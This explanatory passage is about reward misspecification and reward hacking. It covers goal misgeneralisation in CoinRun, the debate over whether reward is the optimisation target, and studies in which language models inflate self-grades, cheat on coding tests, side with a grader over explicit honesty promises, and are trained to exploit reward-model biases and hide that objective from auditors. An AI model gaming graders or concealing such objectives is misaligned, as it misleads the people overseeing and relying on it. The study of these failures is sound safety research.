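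The researchers could read the scoring rule, but the best policy also depended on where the targets were and how soon they reappeared. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a full race takes 120 seconds and hits 40 targets, while one circle of the lagoon takes 7.5 seconds and hits three. Racing then hits a target every 3 seconds, and circling hits one every 2.5 seconds. Anyone who had timed the targets could have predicted the circling by comparing these rates, but someone who only read the rule would have had no reason to time them.

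DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward that isn't derived from a potential function. The bonus for reaching B, which kept the agent on the A-B-C map going back and forth, is another reward of this kind.

The environment also includes whatever produces the score. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025), a language model writes an answer, grades it from 0 to 1 and receives the grade as its reward. An honest grade for an imperfect answer is below 1, so the model earns the most reward by giving every answer a 1, even if it is nonsense. In the experiments, the models did inflate their grades. Someone who knew only that the reward equals the grade, and assumed that an independent examiner gave it, would have expected training to improve the answers instead.

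### A reward that is almost right

OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have kept the boat from circling. But a reward learned from feedback can be accurate on the answers people check and still favour a bad policy, because training changes which answers the model gives.

Suppose a language model gives sound answers 99.9% of the time and cites an invented source in the other 0.1%. The true reward is 1 for a sound answer and 0 for an invented source. The learned reward is also 1 for a sound answer, but 10 for an invented source. On the answers the model gives now, the learned reward's average error is only 0.001 × 10 = 0.01. A developer who checks 1,000 answers has a 37% chance of seeing no invented source.

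According to the earlier formula, ideal training with a KL penalty multiplies the odds of producing an invented source rather than a sound answer by $e^{9/\beta}$, where 9 is the gap between their learned rewards.

| | Answers with an invented source | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 0.999 |
| After training, β = 2 | 8.3% | 0.917 |
| After training, β = 1 | 89% | 0.11 |
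| After training, β = 0.5 | Over 99.99% | Almost 0 |

A lower average error would not necessarily help. If invented sources were ten times rarer and the learned reward gave them 12.3, the average error would fall to about 0.0012, but training with β = 1 would again produce them 89% of the time. Making an answer ten times rarer cuts its contribution to the average error tenfold, but 2.3 extra points of reward cancel the effect of the added rarity on training.

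A limit on the learned reward's largest error would help, but nobody can check every possible answer. If the learned reward were never off by more than 0.01 on any answer, the policy it ranks highest would fall short of the best policy by at most 0.02 in true reward.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) uses the same formula to trace how a systematic shift in raters could pass through the reward model into the trained model's answers. If β were 0.1, a half-point change in the reward difference between two answers would change their odds by a factor of about 148. Nobody has yet measured the size of such effects in real systems.

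A learned reward can rank every outcome correctly and still favour the wrong policy. Suppose three outcomes are truly worth 0, 1 and 2, and the learned reward gives them 0, 1 and 5. A policy that gets the best outcome 30% of the time and the worst 70% of the time has a true average of 0.6 but a learned average of 1.5. Training on the learned reward therefore favours it over a policy that always gets the middle outcome, which is worth 1 on both scales.

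*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* examines when a policy can improve on one reward while getting worse on another. If policies may choose actions at random in any proportion, this is always possible unless one of the rewards is constant or the two are equivalent. A developer therefore can't rule out the problem just by showing that the learned reward resembles the true one, although the theorem doesn't show that training will find such a policy or that the drop in true reward will be large.

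Lamparth and colleagues credit several earlier papers, including *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* by Fluri and colleagues, with versions of this gap between testing and training. They prove that an attempt to remove a bias from a reward model can succeed, strengthen some other bias or make the trained model worse, and get the same score on a fixed set of test answers in each case, even if the testers know the true reward of every answer. None of the 30 published attempts they surveyed came with the evidence needed to tell these cases apart.

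Testers can distinguish them by using answers from a policy trained on the repaired reward, if they also track other features, such as confidence. A version that needs less compute is to have the starting model write many answers and keep the highest-scoring one. In the example with invented sources, the best of 100 answers would contain an invented source 9.5% of the time, and the best of 1,000 would contain one 63% of the time. The developer would see the problem before training, but only by reading the winning answers.

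### The coin at the end of the level

The boat earned a high score in a way its designers disliked, but a trained agent can also pass up reward that it is able to collect. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents in CoinRun with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

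This is called goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in a new environment but acts as if it had a different reward, so it scores badly on the real one. "Reach the coin" and "run to the right" had earned exactly the same reward on every training level, so nothing in the training data favoured the first rule over the second.

Success rates can hide this failure, because an agent that ignores the coin may still run into it. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, so it does not show that the agent was even partly going for the coin.

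Agents went for the coin far more reliably when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. The reward was the same in all these experiments, so examining it could not have shown which agent would go for the coin.

An inspector who also knew the training levels could have listed the features that always went with reward, including "at the right-hand end", but the list wouldn't have shown which feature the agent would learn. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, where colour and shape predicted the reward equally well. When they then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem in about 89% of cases. They expect agents to prefer features that are easier to learn or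 that bring success more often, but this is only a rough guide.

In another maze, the agent needed keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though the extra keys could not earn it any reward.

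Reading the value function would not have given the right prediction for CoinRun either. In the CoinRun agent that Hilton and colleagues edited, objects such as coins and buzzsaws had explained changes in the value estimates. In Langosco and colleagues' agent, the coin made no discernible difference to the value, which was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere and highest just in front of the end wall. An inspector might therefore have expected the agent to stop there. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through and kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

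The value function and the policy had therefore learned different rules, neither of which was "get the coin", although they had trained together on the same reward. These are small networks in simple games, and "run to the right" is an observer's description of the behaviour. But when the wall was permeable, "run to the right" predicted the agent's behaviour better than "go to the wall" did.

### Do trained systems pursue reward?

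Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reinforcement learning generally does not produce agents that try to maximise reward, though people often describe it that way. The essay mainly concerns policy-gradient methods, which use the reward to make some actions more likely in similar situations.

In Turner's example, a person presses a button to reward a robot when it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations behind that behaviour, such as "if there is trash ahead, grab it". Later, the robot may learn that the button causes these updates. But training has strengthened only its habits of dealing with trash, not a plan to get the button pressed, so it has no particular reason to seize the button. Turner would call it a reward optimiser only if it reliably chose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward.

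If Turner is right, a reward formula describes how training will change a system, not what the system will aim for. To predict its aims, one would have to know what it was computing when it received rewards.

Turner answers the objection that training selects agents that get a lot of reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for anything that always goes with reward. If the goal is the only red object, training also selects agents that reach red objects. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, but people mostly pursue other things. Turner also answers the objection that some learning algorithms provably converge to the policy with the highest reward. These proofs, Turner says, need conditions that don't hold for agents in the real world, which can't safely try every action.

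*When is reward ever the optimization target?* (2024) cites an objection to this argument from the writer Gwern, who says that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The original argument is weakest for systems that plan with an explicit measure of success. AlphaZero, for example, searches for moves that lead to a win, which is also what its reward measures.

Part of the dispute comes from the word "target". *Two notions of a goal* (2025) distinguishes the states an agent aims for from the measure of success that shapes its learning. Reward can shape an agent's learning without being what the agent aims for. Turner and the critics could agree that training adjusts a policy to increase reward while disagreeing about what the trained policy aims for.

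Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed Turner's essay, agrees that it isn't true by definition that systems pursue reward. But he considers various forms of reward-seeking very likely, and points to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that cheated on tests of its code. Turner thinks such cheating satisfies the task's specification in an unintended way and doesn't show that the model values the reward itself. Still, he now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models already know what a reward is when reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen reasoning about it.

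*Physics of RL* (2026) uses a simple mathematical model to study when this would happen. On each task, the system can either use a skill specific to that task or reason about what the grader (the program or model that assigns the score) will reward. A coding trick may help only with similar code, but practice in predicting what a grader will reward could help on many tasks. In the mathematical model, training on more varied tasks can therefore make this reasoning dominant even if it was rare at first.

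This result assumes that thinking about the grader gives an advantage on average and carries over to new tasks at least as well as the specific skills do. *Physics of RL* acknowledges that some of its assumptions are unrealistic and proposes experiments to test them. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* adds that the outcome can depend on which strategies a model tries first, because a strategy that succeeds early is used more often and so has more chances to succeed. Two models trained on the same reward could then learn different ways to get it.

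### Changing what a model thinks the grader wants

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow what they believe a grader rewards. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run that had no safety training, and trained copies of each on invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other set, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership preferred finishing the task. The copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

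| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader was said to reward completion | Broke the promise if the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The tendency to side with the grader over users or developers also grew in tests of coding style, although its strength varied between tests. In gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, training to cheat on tasks raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points.

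In each row of the table, both copies had the same history of rewards up to the invented documents. An inspector with a perfect account of that reward could not have predicted that one late copy would usually break the promise and the other would usually keep it. To predict how a model like this will behave, an inspector also has to know what the model believes the current grader wants, and that belief may be false.

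These results are hard to reconcile with the view that training only builds task-specific habits. They don't refute Turner's narrower claim, because Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it follows the grader as an end in itself or to protect some other aim. The researchers also tested versions without safety training, so a released model might behave differently.

### Side effects of rewarding cheating

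Training a model to pass software tests may affect its honesty in conversation, even though the reward has no term for honesty. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier experiments, including a 2025 paper by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which training on open cheating made language models misbehave more on prompts unlike those in training. They suggest that such models learn to treat getting the grader's approval as separate from doing the task.

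Developers can partly prevent this with inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt permits or requests the behaviour that the reward encourages, so that cheating no longer violates the instructions. The same reward can then have different effects on the model's behaviour in other situations, depending on whether the prompt gave permission. Inoculation isn't fully reliable, and models trained this way can still show the behaviour where nobody wants it.

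*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) studies how further training affects rules a model has already learned. The researchers trained gpt-oss-20b, a smaller open OpenAI model, to follow five rules, one of which forbade gaming evaluations. Two others were arbitrary preferences, for certain cheeses and for America, which made rule-following easy to measure. They then trained the model on coding tasks that rewarded cheating.

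The study measured cheating with programming problems whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating or by writing special cases for the tests. On one set of problems, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38% after the coding training. Models that had first learned the rules also learned to cheat. Adding a reward for following the rules during this training did not reduce cheating.

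Training that rewarded breaking the rules often weakened the preference for America as well. Someone reviewing a reward for computer code would be unlikely to test a model's opinion of American companies. But on written tasks unlike the coding ones, the models that had learned the rules still cheated less than the original model did after the same training. A reviewer could not have predicted from the reward alone which learned behaviors would persist.

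### What a list of flaws can predict

Knowing a reward's flaws can still help a great deal. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks and colleagues, describes a game in which four teams investigated a language model that its creators had trained to exploit biases in reward models and to conceal this. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a public version from Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it in three stages:

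1. The model learned from invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for answers that recommend films or give a country's population in brackets.
2. It learned from pairs of its own answers to prefer those that exploited more of the biases. The researchers left five biases out of this stage.
3. It learned to hide its objective from an automated interviewer.

After the second stage, the model also more often exploited the five biases that had been left out, which it had read about but never been trained to act on. Anyone with the list could therefore have predicted behaviour missing from the preference data. The list also includes a reason for the model's secrecy, since one of the 52 biases was an extremely low score for answers that admit to flaws caused by this kind of training.

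Without the list, the model was much harder to investigate. After the third stage, it almost never revealed its objective, even when the interviewer already knew the secret. The researchers also had the model write the user's next message, or continue a text about an assistant with strange habits. Marks and colleagues had obtained relevant information from their model in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples with these methods, but both had almost no success in the replication.

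Looking inside the network gave a better lead. A sparse autoencoder trained on the original Llama contained a feature that activated when the altered model recommended a film, used needless decimals or urged people to vote. It also activated on the invented documents about reward-model biases. But in the original Llama it responded mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry, so an auditor who didn't know the secret might not have understood what linked these cases. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know whether finding the feature would have helped a team.

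The list made the test simple. The researchers wrote 100 prompts for each of ten biases and counted how often the model exploited them. But they had built the model around the list and had even given it the list to read. The experiment therefore shows how useful it can be to know a reward's flaws when a model has learned to exploit them, but not how often ordinary training produces such a model.

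Ordinary models provide some indirect evidence. Fein and colleagues note that language models trained with human feedback show biases involving length, position, overconfidence and agreement with the user, and suggest reward hacking as a possible source. They found all four kinds of bias in reward models. This makes a connection plausible, but the language models could also have acquired these biases from their original training text.

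A reward model can make a habit more common without rewarding the habit itself. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), a language model's better answers tended to contain the keyword "AI". Several outside reward models, including SARM, scored answers with the keyword slightly lower than otherwise similar answers without it. But when they were used to pick the best of several answers from this language model, they could still favour those with the keyword, because those answers were better in other ways. An inspector could therefore be right that the reward models don't reward the keyword itself, but wrong to expect it to become rarer.

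To catch this, the inspector has to score the answers the language model actually writes, much as Luo and colleagues scored runs of their robot's initial policy. A comment on *From personas to intentions* suggests interpreting preference models directly to predict what trained language models will be motivated to do. A good test would record the predictions before training and include behaviours the reward model doesn't obviously favour, such as using a harmless keyword.
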